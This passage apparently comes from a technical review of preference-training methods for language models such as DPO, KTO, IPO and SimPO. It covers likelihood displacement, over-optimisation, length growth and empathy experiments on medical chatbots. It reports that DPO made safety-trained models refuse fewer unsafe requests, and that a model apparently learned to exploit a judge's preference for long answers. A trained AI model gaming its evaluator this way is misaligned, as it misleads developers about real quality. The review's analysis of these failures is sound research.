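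Another problem with truly unpaired feedback is that the desirable and undesirable examples may come from different kinds of prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty or unpleasantness cannot explain why one was preferred. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so its thumbs-up come mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-down from coding requests. Similarly, patients may click thumbs-down on a medical chatbot's replies because the news is bad. KTO would then make accurate bad news less likely, even if it was kindly worded.

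Jung and colleagues simulated this mismatch with a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model. Most of the desirable examples came from one set of tasks and most of the undesirable ones from another. When only a quarter of the prompts had both kinds of response, KTO made the model worse than before on the tasks that supplied mainly undesirable examples. Their own method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), gives more weight to undesirable examples whose prompts resemble those of desirable ones, and it improved the model in the same test.

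Jung and colleagues then built three datasets closer to real feedback by treating responses with the top helpfulness score as thumbs-up and all others as thumbs-down. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three, and they suggest that it may need a stronger starting model to cope with mismatched prompts. The tests come from the creators of a rival method, but the cause they identify is plausible, and a developer can check for it by comparing the prompts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses.

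### The 2024 human evaluation

Ethayarajh and colleagues provided early evidence that people might prefer KTO's responses to DPO's. They trained two seven-billion-parameter Mistral models, one with KTO and one with DPO, on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations between people and an assistant. They randomly selected 256 multi-turn conversations from its test set and had both models write the next reply. Workers at an outside annotation service compared each model's reply with the human-written one from the dataset and chose the more appropriate of the two. Excluding questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, left 214 comparisons for each model.

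| | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the target, human judges | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 |
| Win rate against the target, GPT-4 as judge | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| Human judgements that matched GPT-4's | 68.7% | 65.9% |

The margins are 90% intervals. The difference in win rates is statistically significant when humans judge but not when GPT-4 does. A 95% interval for the human difference runs from about 2 to 20 points, so KTO's advantage could be large or very small.

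The two judges also agreed less than the last row suggests. If GPT-4's overall win rates held for these 214 prompts, chance alone would have made it match the human verdicts on KTO's replies about 57% of the time. That puts Cohen's kappa at about 0.27, which is low. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the gap between KTO and DPO was wider when people judged the replies because KTO is closer to what people value, but the experiment does not test that explanation. The human judges may have applied different standards of appropriateness from GPT-4's.

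Workers did not compare KTO's replies directly with DPO's. The study infers the difference from how often each beat the target reply, so the estimate depends partly on the quality of the targets. It covers one base model and one dataset, and its single question about appropriateness combines helpfulness, tone and fluency. Removing the specialist questions made the workers' choices more reliable, but it also removed many of the cases in which a fluent reply could be seriously wrong. For a medical chatbot, the result is encouraging about general conversation but provides almost no evidence about the safety of the advice.

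In the same paper, a third model was trained on only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. With GPT-4 as judge, it won 63.1% of comparisons, about the same as the DPO model trained on all the pairs. This is good evidence that KTO can work without pairs, at least when the single responses come from a carefully collected dataset.

### Later comparisons with DPO

Later studies have not found a consistent winner. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* found that KTO clearly beat DPO on the same dataset.

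Differences in settings may explain much of the conflict. Jung and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that rate, and say its best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. KTO also gives each response half the weight that DPO does at the start of training (0.25 versus 0.5). *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* tried a range of $\beta$ values for each method, but it also used a different base model.

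On UltraFeedback, the better method in that study depended on the test. After a search over $\beta$, DPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than KTO on AlpacaEval 2 (18.4% against 17.4%). KTO scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations (5.98 against 5.52 out of 10), and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions (25.7% against 19.2%).

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* reports that, in one run on Anthropic-HH with $\beta = 0.1$, KTO's average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 during training, while the win rate fell by 6.6%. This qualifies an earlier finding by Ethayarajh and colleagues that KTO kept responses about as long as before, even without prior SFT. In their experiments, DPO without SFT made responses much longer.

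Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, returned to the weighting function, the part of prospect theory that KTO had left out. They found that KTO, DPO and a third method achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when trained on new responses collected from the model during training as when trained on a fixed dataset. They closed this gap on the fixed data with two changes inspired by the weighting function, which were to update the reference model regularly and to limit how much each token's probability ratio could count. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which could help for reasons unrelated to human perception. All the win rates came from a model judge.

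## How preference training can damage text and how the damage is limited

DPO and IPO depend only on the margin, so neither loss changes when the chosen and rejected responses become less likely by the same factor. Suppose a Model C reaches the running example's margin of 5 with a log-ratio of −10 for the warm reply and −15 for the curt one. It makes the warm reply about 22,000 times less likely, while Model A made it about seven times as likely, but both models have a DPO loss of 0.474 and an IPO loss of 0.

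KTO's summed loss is 0.918 for Model C and 0.876 for Model A, so the damage raises the loss only slightly. KTO's upward push on the warm reply also weakens as the reply's probability falls. The push has three-quarters of its full strength at a log-ratio of −10 and about 2% at −50.

A fall like this is called likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For the medical chatbot, a shift from one sympathetic wording to another would be benign, even if it lowered an overlap score, as DPO did in Tsai and Chen's experiment. A shift towards false reassurance would be catastrophic, but the training loss would look the same in both cases.

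### How a preference for "No" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues studied displacement in a very simple setting, in which models gave a one-token answer agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

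| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

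The probability went to harmless variants of the chosen answer when the two answers were opposites, but much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning when the answers meant nearly the same thing.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. Its last layer holds a list of numbers $W_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's score is the inner product of that list with the model's hidden state $h$, a summary of the text so far. The margin between two single-token answers therefore depends on $\langle W_{y_w} - W_{y_l},\, h\rangle$, and training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary by an amount proportional to

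$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

Suppose the lists differ in only one number, which runs from denial to agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, so training pushes the hidden state towards agreement. The scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" then change in the proportions −2, −1 and +1, so "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

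In longer responses the hidden states matter too. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score should mean more displacement. This was tested by training models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from different parts of the CHES ranking. The ranking matched the severity of displacement perfectly, and in the lowest-scoring sets the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

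This finding complicates the case for minimal differences between responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues want pairs that differ in few ways, so that the model learns only the intended lesson, while Razin and colleagues want pairs that are clearly distinct. Edit distance was a poor guide, so two replies with similar wording need not have a high CHES score. A developer who removes only the warmth from a doctor-approved reply should still check whether the approved version becomes less likely during training.

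In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests, but displacement made them refuse fewer. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals higher. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

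Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Razin and colleagues report similar displacement with IPO, but they did not test KTO.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace some of the lost probability to the way models turn scores into probabilities. Suppose one training step pushes down a rejected token $y_l$. For a step of size $\eta$, the score of token $z$ changes by

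$$\eta\,\pi(z \mid x) \;\;\text{if } z \neq y_l, \qquad \eta\,\big(\pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big) \;\;\text{if } z = y_l$$

Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows one large step, with $\eta = 1$, in a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80.3% |
| Second | 20% | 13.9% |
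| Third | 9% | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token's probability could fall by at most one percentage point, yet the leading token's probability rose by ten, almost all of it from tokens that the training step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is most severe when the rejected response was already unlikely, as it often is when another model or a person wrote it. If the chosen response is also far from what the model would write, it can lose probability too.

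To test whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked several kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO. They also measured the probability of the model's top choice for each next token, given the beginning of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, which means the model grew more confident in whatever it already favoured. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why tuned models sometimes repeat phrases, though their measurements do not test that directly.

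Later work has refined this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks correctly but that still produce large, noisy gradients. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the downward push grows fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and argues that an optimiser that avoids these regions reduces squeezing. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) instead weakens the downward push on the rejected response. Outside DPO, *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration of probability, and a loss of variety, in reinforcement learning.

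Ren and Sutherland's analysis supports training on pairs that the model wrote itself, because its own rejected responses start out fairly likely. Such pairs may reduce squeezing, but they do not prevent displacement, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though the models had written all their own pairs.

### Over-optimisation

Some fall in the chosen response's probability may be normal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an argument for this that starts from the usual SFT stage. If SFT has taught the reference model to write like the chosen responses, then averaging over those responses is much like averaging over the reference model's own output:

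$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[r_\theta(x, y_w)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$. A KL divergence is never negative, so under this approximation the average log-ratio of the chosen responses has to fall as the model moves away from the reference. But the approximation is loose, and the fall is not inevitable, since the chosen responses in Razin and colleagues' low-CHES pairs became more likely.

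Whether such a fall does harm depends on how far it goes. Over-optimisation means a model keeps improving on its training objective while its real quality stalls or declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in training with a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested for it in DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

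As KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell under all three methods. When a small $\beta$ allowed a lot of drift, the best checkpoint usually came after a quarter of one pass through the data. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates roughly followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had used:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data, and when $b$ is positive the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this formula.

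IPO drifted less than DPO at the same $\beta$ and was less prone to over-optimisation. It showed little or no over-optimisation with the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. These results on real text give some support to the theoretical case for a fixed target, though the task was summarisation and a model judged the output. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4 to score qualities such as coherence and correctness. Quality eventually declined under DPO, IPO and KTO as KL divergence grew.

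A developer can't detect the peak from the usual training statistics. In the summarisation experiments, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs a model ranked correctly was closely related to its win rate.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the chosen response's probability in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models (7 and 35 billion parameters) and estimated win rates with a reward model. The best win rates often came from models whose probabilities fell in the middle of the range, rather than from those that gave chosen responses the highest probability and rejected ones the lowest. Under DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two probabilities went with lower win rates.

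Models that kept the likelihood of the chosen responses higher did better on two sets of factual questions, while those that let it fall somewhat wrote more varied text and often had higher win rates. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best win rate may therefore get one that answers factual questions less accurately, which would be a poor choice for a medical chatbot.

### Growth in length

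DPO can make responses much longer even when the preference data barely favour long ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic-HH, where chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The DPO model's answers averaged about twice that length, and smaller values of $\beta$ made them even longer.

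To find out why, the researchers examined the reward implied by DPO, which is $\beta$ times a response's log-ratio. This reward had little or no relationship with length among the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation among the model's own answers. A developer who checked the training data for a length bias would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

Length also distorts evaluation. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's win rates for a group of models correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. In their own DPO run, the win rate peaked within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. They suspect that the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers and then learned little else.

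Growth in output length and likelihood displacement seem to be separate problems. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the probability of chosen responses and the length of a model's output, so checking for one won't reliably reveal the other.

### Variety in words and in substance

Two simple metrics measure how varied a set of replies is. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams that are different from one another:

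$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the set}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the set}}$$

Suppose a chatbot opens one reply with "I am sorry to hear that" and another with "I am sorry you are hurting". The two openings contain twelve words, nine of them unique, so distinct-1 is 0.75. They contain ten two-word sequences, eight of them unique, so distinct-2 is 0.8. Longer text repeats common words more often, which lowers the score, so Shi and colleagues use a version that corrects for length.

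Self-BLEU applies BLEU within the set, scoring each of $N$ replies against all the others and averaging:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\; \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

A high self-BLEU means that the replies resemble each other, so higher is worse if the developer wants variety.

Distinct-n can be calculated over many replies to one prompt or over one reply to each of many prompts, and the two scores measure different kinds of variety. A chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same question can still have a high distinct-n across a hundred questions.

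This distinction helps reconcile two findings. Ren and Sutherland saw models concentrate probability on their top choices, which should reduce variety, but Shi and colleagues found that DPO and IPO increased distinct-n across prompts. Shi and colleagues also tracked variety for a single prompt, using the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly. Entropy rose early in training and later fell, while distinct-n kept rising. They interpret the late stage as bad variety, in which the model favours irrelevant or nonsensical tokens, so distinct-n can rise while the text gets worse.

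Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that found much less varied output after reinforcement learning with a reward model than after SFT. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the apparent trade-off between variety and quality may come from measuring both badly. They recommend measuring functional diversity, meaning whether a user would see two responses as meaningfully different, which depends on the task. Two stories should differ in plot or setting, while two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in method but should reach the same answer.

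In a study with 22 annotators and 105 pairs of responses, the share of differing vocabulary had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's judgements of meaningful difference. Model judges told what kind of difference mattered for each task reached 0.90 to 0.94. When Jain and colleagues put the same criteria into prompts, three commercial chat models gave more functionally different responses where variety was useful and stayed consistent where it was not. For example, the models usually compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor, but with the new prompts they made other comparisons.

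These results show that a finished chat model can still produce varied answers when a prompt asks for them. Jain and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so it remains unclear whether training makes a model's ordinary answers less varied. The useful test for the medical chatbot would be whether it can express sympathy in several ways while recommending the same dose each time.

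### Keeping the chosen response likely

Several remedies add a term that depends on the chosen response's own probability. The most common is an SFT term with weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $r_w$ as the log-ratio of the chosen response, its loss is

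$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

When $r_w$ is negative, the objective pushes the chosen response up $1 + \lambda$ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced anchored objectives, which specify whether training should raise or lower the probability of each response. One version raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. This is KTO's loss with the reference point fixed at zero. Another version deliberately lowers both probabilities, the rejected one more, for cases where the model already writes better than the chosen responses.

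The table shows how these changes affect the three models in the running example. Losses can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Loss ($\beta = \tau = 0.1$) | Model A (+2, −3) | Model B (−2, −7) | Model C (−10, −15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| IPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KTO, $z_0 = 1$ | 0.876 | 0.884 | 0.918 |
| DPO with SFT term, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.874 | 0.914 | 0.994 |
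| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.474 | 0.554 | 0.974 |
| Anchored, raising the chosen response | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.913 |

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the SFT term stopped refusal rates from falling, but filtering the pairs by CHES score raised them further. Shi and colleagues tried four weights for the term and found that it made little difference to performance unless it changed the probability of the chosen responses. The term could also raise that probability too much.

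The SFT term and DPO-Positive both keep the chosen responses likely, so if those responses contain bad advice or come from a weaker model, the trained model remains likely to reproduce their faults. Anchored objectives avoid this only if the developer knows whether the chosen responses are better than the model's own. The version that raises the likelihood of the chosen response also has a training signal that weakens during training, as KTO's does.

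Ren and Sutherland suggest a different remedy, which is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. The rejected response then starts out more likely, so pushing it down causes less squeezing. Model judges compared the result with ordinary SFT followed by the same amount of DPO:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
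| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

As the first row shows, the model is slightly worse until DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland note that both responses in a pair are often reasonably good. Teaching the model to imitate the rejected replies first would be much riskier if they contained dangerous medical advice.

### Length penalties and length normalisation

Park and colleagues limit growth in length by adding a term to the margin:

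$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

If the chosen response is longer, the length term raises the pair's margin from the start, so the model learns less from the pair. Suppose the warm, chosen reply has 60 tokens and the curt, rejected one has 20. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the pair's gradient weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.40. If the chosen reply were instead 40 tokens shorter than the rejected one, the weight would rise to 0.60.

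On Anthropic-HH, the length penalty brought answers close to the SFT model's length without a significant change in win rate. Models trained with the penalty had win rates up to about 20% higher than ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of similar length. But the penalty deals only with length. The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues found that it did not prevent over-optimisation and might make it worse.

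SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, averages log-probabilities over tokens and drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. A response no longer counts for more just because it is longer, and the developer needs no memory for a reference model.

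SimPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, though. With the same lengths of 60 and 20 tokens, the gap between the two averages is 0.80 under the reference model, 0.98 under Model A and 1.38 under Model C. Model C would have the lowest SimPO loss even though it made both replies far less likely, because the same fall in total log-probability lowers a short reply's average more. Averaging can also cause other problems. In the summarisation tests by Grinsztajn and colleagues, endless punctuation was worse with averaged log-ratios, although those tests kept the reference model.

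*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO counts the likelihood of long responses, to separate a preference for length from other preferences. It reports that answers became 10–40% shorter and performance improved.

### Updating the reference model

As DPO's margin grows, its loss curve flattens. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard for a model to recover once the chosen responses start to lose probability. They therefore update the reference model during training. A soft update blends a share of the trained model's parameters into the reference model at every step, while a hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the trained one at fixed intervals.

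They applied both to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, starting from either the base model after SFT or the ready-made Instruct version. The table gives win rates as percentages, with those for AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length.

| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| DPO, soft update | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
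| DPO, hard update | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| IPO, soft update | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| IPO, hard update | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| KTO, soft update | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| KTO, hard update | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

Updating the reference model raised all twelve AlpacaEval 2 scores, and 23 of the 24 scores across both benchmarks. The gain was largest for IPO on the base model, where the AlpacaEval 2 score roughly doubled.

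Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO, IPO and KTO from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences between those scores and their own could come from details of the training. The half-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 for KTO with soft updates on the base model is too small to treat as an improvement.

The evidence from dialogue is weaker. GPT-4 compared responses to 500 Anthropic-HH prompts from Pythia models trained with and without hard updates, for three model sizes and all three objectives. The updated version won more often than it lost in seven of the nine comparisons, but only two of the nine gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce with 500 prompts.

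Updating the reference model also removes a safeguard. If a hard update happens when training has reached Model C, the log-ratios return to zero and the warm reply's probability, already reduced 22,000-fold, becomes the new baseline. The KTO and DPO-Positive losses would then no longer reflect that earlier fall. A developer who updates the reference model should therefore keep a copy of the original and continue to measure drift from it.

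### Stopping early

Early stopping keeps the loss function unchanged but limits how far training can optimise it. It takes little effort, but the developer has to save checkpoints and evaluate the text they generate, because the training loss doesn't show when text quality peaks. Training may also end before the model has fully learned the targeted behaviour.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that take less work to measure. The first is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely tokens after an initial rise, which often coincided with the peak in win rate under DPO and IPO. The second is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which means the model is sampling unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch language mid-reply. Neither sign would necessarily reveal a fluent factual error.

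An early peak can also be a sign of a problem the developer could fix. In Park and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO peaked almost at once, but the run with a length penalty kept improving for two passes through the data. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and less than 40% of the KL divergence, and its answers were almost half as long.

### Using DPO to remove repetition

Preference training can also repair text if the rejected responses show the fault the developer wants to remove. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, worked on models that transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. Such models sometimes loop, repeating a word or passage until they reach the length limit. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, and one looping request can nearly double the computing time for a whole group of requests.

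After SFT, Cardoso and colleagues applied DPO with looping transcriptions as the rejected responses. This cut the rate of degenerate output by up to 87.6%, while transcription accuracy stayed the same or improved. Their two final models looped on 0.40% and 0.20% of pages.

The squeezing effect may explain why DPO helped here. The model gives loops high probability, so training against them takes probability from the loops rather than from other responses. A looping transcription also differs from a correct one far more than two polite refusals differ from each other. However, transcription has a single right answer, so the result doesn't show whether the same training would keep a chatbot's replies varied.

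*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) uses pairs of repetitive and non-repetitive text to compare DPO with a method that corrects individual tokens. DPO's preference labels apply only to whole responses, so the model needs many pairs to learn where repetition begins.

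## Experiments on empathy and emotional support

Tsai and Chen trained one small model with SFT, DPO and KTO on the same dialogues. The DPO version sounded the most comforting but shared less wording with the reference replies, while the KTO version scored almost the same as SFT. In other experiments on emotional support, DPO also usually changes behaviour more than SFT does, but the results conflict on how it affects other aspects of the text.

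### SFT, DPO and KTO on medical dialogues

Tsai and Chen took about 100,000 exchanges from HealthCareMagic, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. For about half of them, GPT-4o mini rewrote the question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and rewrote the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion. For the rest, Llama 3.1 made the doctor's reply more empathetic and left the question unchanged. They trained the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from another website, which had undergone the same emotional rewriting.

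EmoLLaMA, a language model specialised in emotion, scored each reply on how empathetic, comforting and reassuring it was. The table gives the mean of those three scores and BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts only single words.

| Training | Emotion score | BLEU-1, doctors' replies | BLEU-1, soothing rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| None, with an emotional prompt | 0.64 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
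| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 37.7 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 | 44.5 |
| SFT on empathetic replies, then DPO | 0.65 | 17.6 | 26.7 |

DPO's lead in warmth is small. A prompt alone raised the untrained model's score from 0.54 to 0.64, as much as SFT did, and DPO scored only 0.03 higher. Tsai and Chen give no margins of error. EmoLLaMA rates how strongly a reply expresses an emotion, not how much it would comfort a frightened patient.

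KTO's results may be close to SFT's for one of two reasons, depending on which model KTO started from. The paper describes preference training as refining the SFT model, but the labels in its results suggest that DPO and KTO started from the original Llama model. If KTO started from the SFT model, it may have barely changed that model. If it started from the original, it learned to imitate the soothing rewrites about as well as SFT did, which is plausible because KTO's loss raises the probability of desirable responses.

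### Overlap as a test of medical knowledge

Tsai and Chen use the overlap scores to check whether each model kept its medical knowledge, and conclude that SFT and KTO preserved it better than DPO. They suggest that both responses in a DPO pair already contain the relevant knowledge, so the model learns little of it from the contrast between them.

The doctors' original replies were also the rejected responses in DPO training, which pushed the model away from their wording. A lower overlap with those replies is therefore partly intended.

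This bias doesn't explain the whole difference, because KTO treated the same doctors' replies as undesirable and still scored 27.5 against them. DPO also scored lower than SFT against the soothing rewrites, which were its chosen responses. Likelihood displacement or longer replies could have caused this, although Tsai and Chen did not track the probabilities that would reveal displacement. SFT also has an advantage on this test because it trains the model to predict this kind of text.

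Another result from Tsai and Chen gives more reason to doubt that overlap measures knowledge. They repeated each method after an initial round of SFT on the empathetic replies, and used Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, to pick the most knowledgeable answer. Qwen2.5 favoured the versions with the extra round, whichever method followed. Yet for DPO, the extra round cut BLEU-1 against the rewrites from 37.7 to 26.7, so the two measures can't both be tracking medical knowledge. The model judges' results also conflicted on comfort. Qwen2.5 favoured the DPO model with the extra round, while EmoLLaMA gave it a lower score. No patient or doctor rated any of the replies.

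### Comfort with little medical content

One of the two sets of replies printed in the paper responds to a patient who stopped taking the antidepressant Cymbalta after a few days because of a burning feeling in the feet. The pain has now returned, and the patient asks whether a test can show nerve damage and whether the nerves can recover. The SFT model suggests neuropathy, recommends a neurologist and an MRI of the spine, and names two drugs. The DPO model offers sympathy, an appointment and unspecified "medications and lifestyle adjustments", but names no cause, test or drug. Tsai and Chen acknowledge that DPO's focus on emotional support can sometimes make replies less informative.

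The KTO model gives more information, but some of it is wrong for this patient. It links the symptoms to long-term use of Cymbalta, which the patient took for only a few days.

In the other example, a patient fears having caught HIV months earlier, despite several negative tests since. The DPO reply runs to about 185 words, compared with about 100 for SFT and 90 for KTO, and much of the extra length is reassurance. It also promises antiretroviral medication to reduce the risk of HIV, although preventive treatment must begin within about three days of exposure. The SFT reply states that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV. The KTO reply attributes the patient's red spots to a minor skin infection and never mentions HIV.

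These two examples show that a warm reply can lack medical content and that a reply with more medical content can be wrong. The scores in the table wouldn't reveal either problem. Two examples are too few to establish how often each model makes such mistakes.

### Choosing a support strategy

Empathy also involves deciding what kind of help to give. Someone who has just described a divorce may need acknowledgement before advice. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose among eight strategies, such as validating emotions, sharing information and planning together.

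The researchers expanded 100 existing dialogues into 423 by searching through possible conversations. GPT-4o mini played both speakers, tried several strategies at each turn and scored the replies for empathy, information, human-likeness and strategy, with strategy weighted seven times as heavily as each of the others. High-scoring replies and the original ones became the chosen responses, and low-scoring alternatives became the rejected ones.

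When crowd workers compared 100 of these pairs, they preferred the chosen response's strategy in 61% of cases and the rejected response's in 15%. For empathy, the figures were closer, at 46% and 33%, so the pairs give a clearer training signal for strategy than for empathy.

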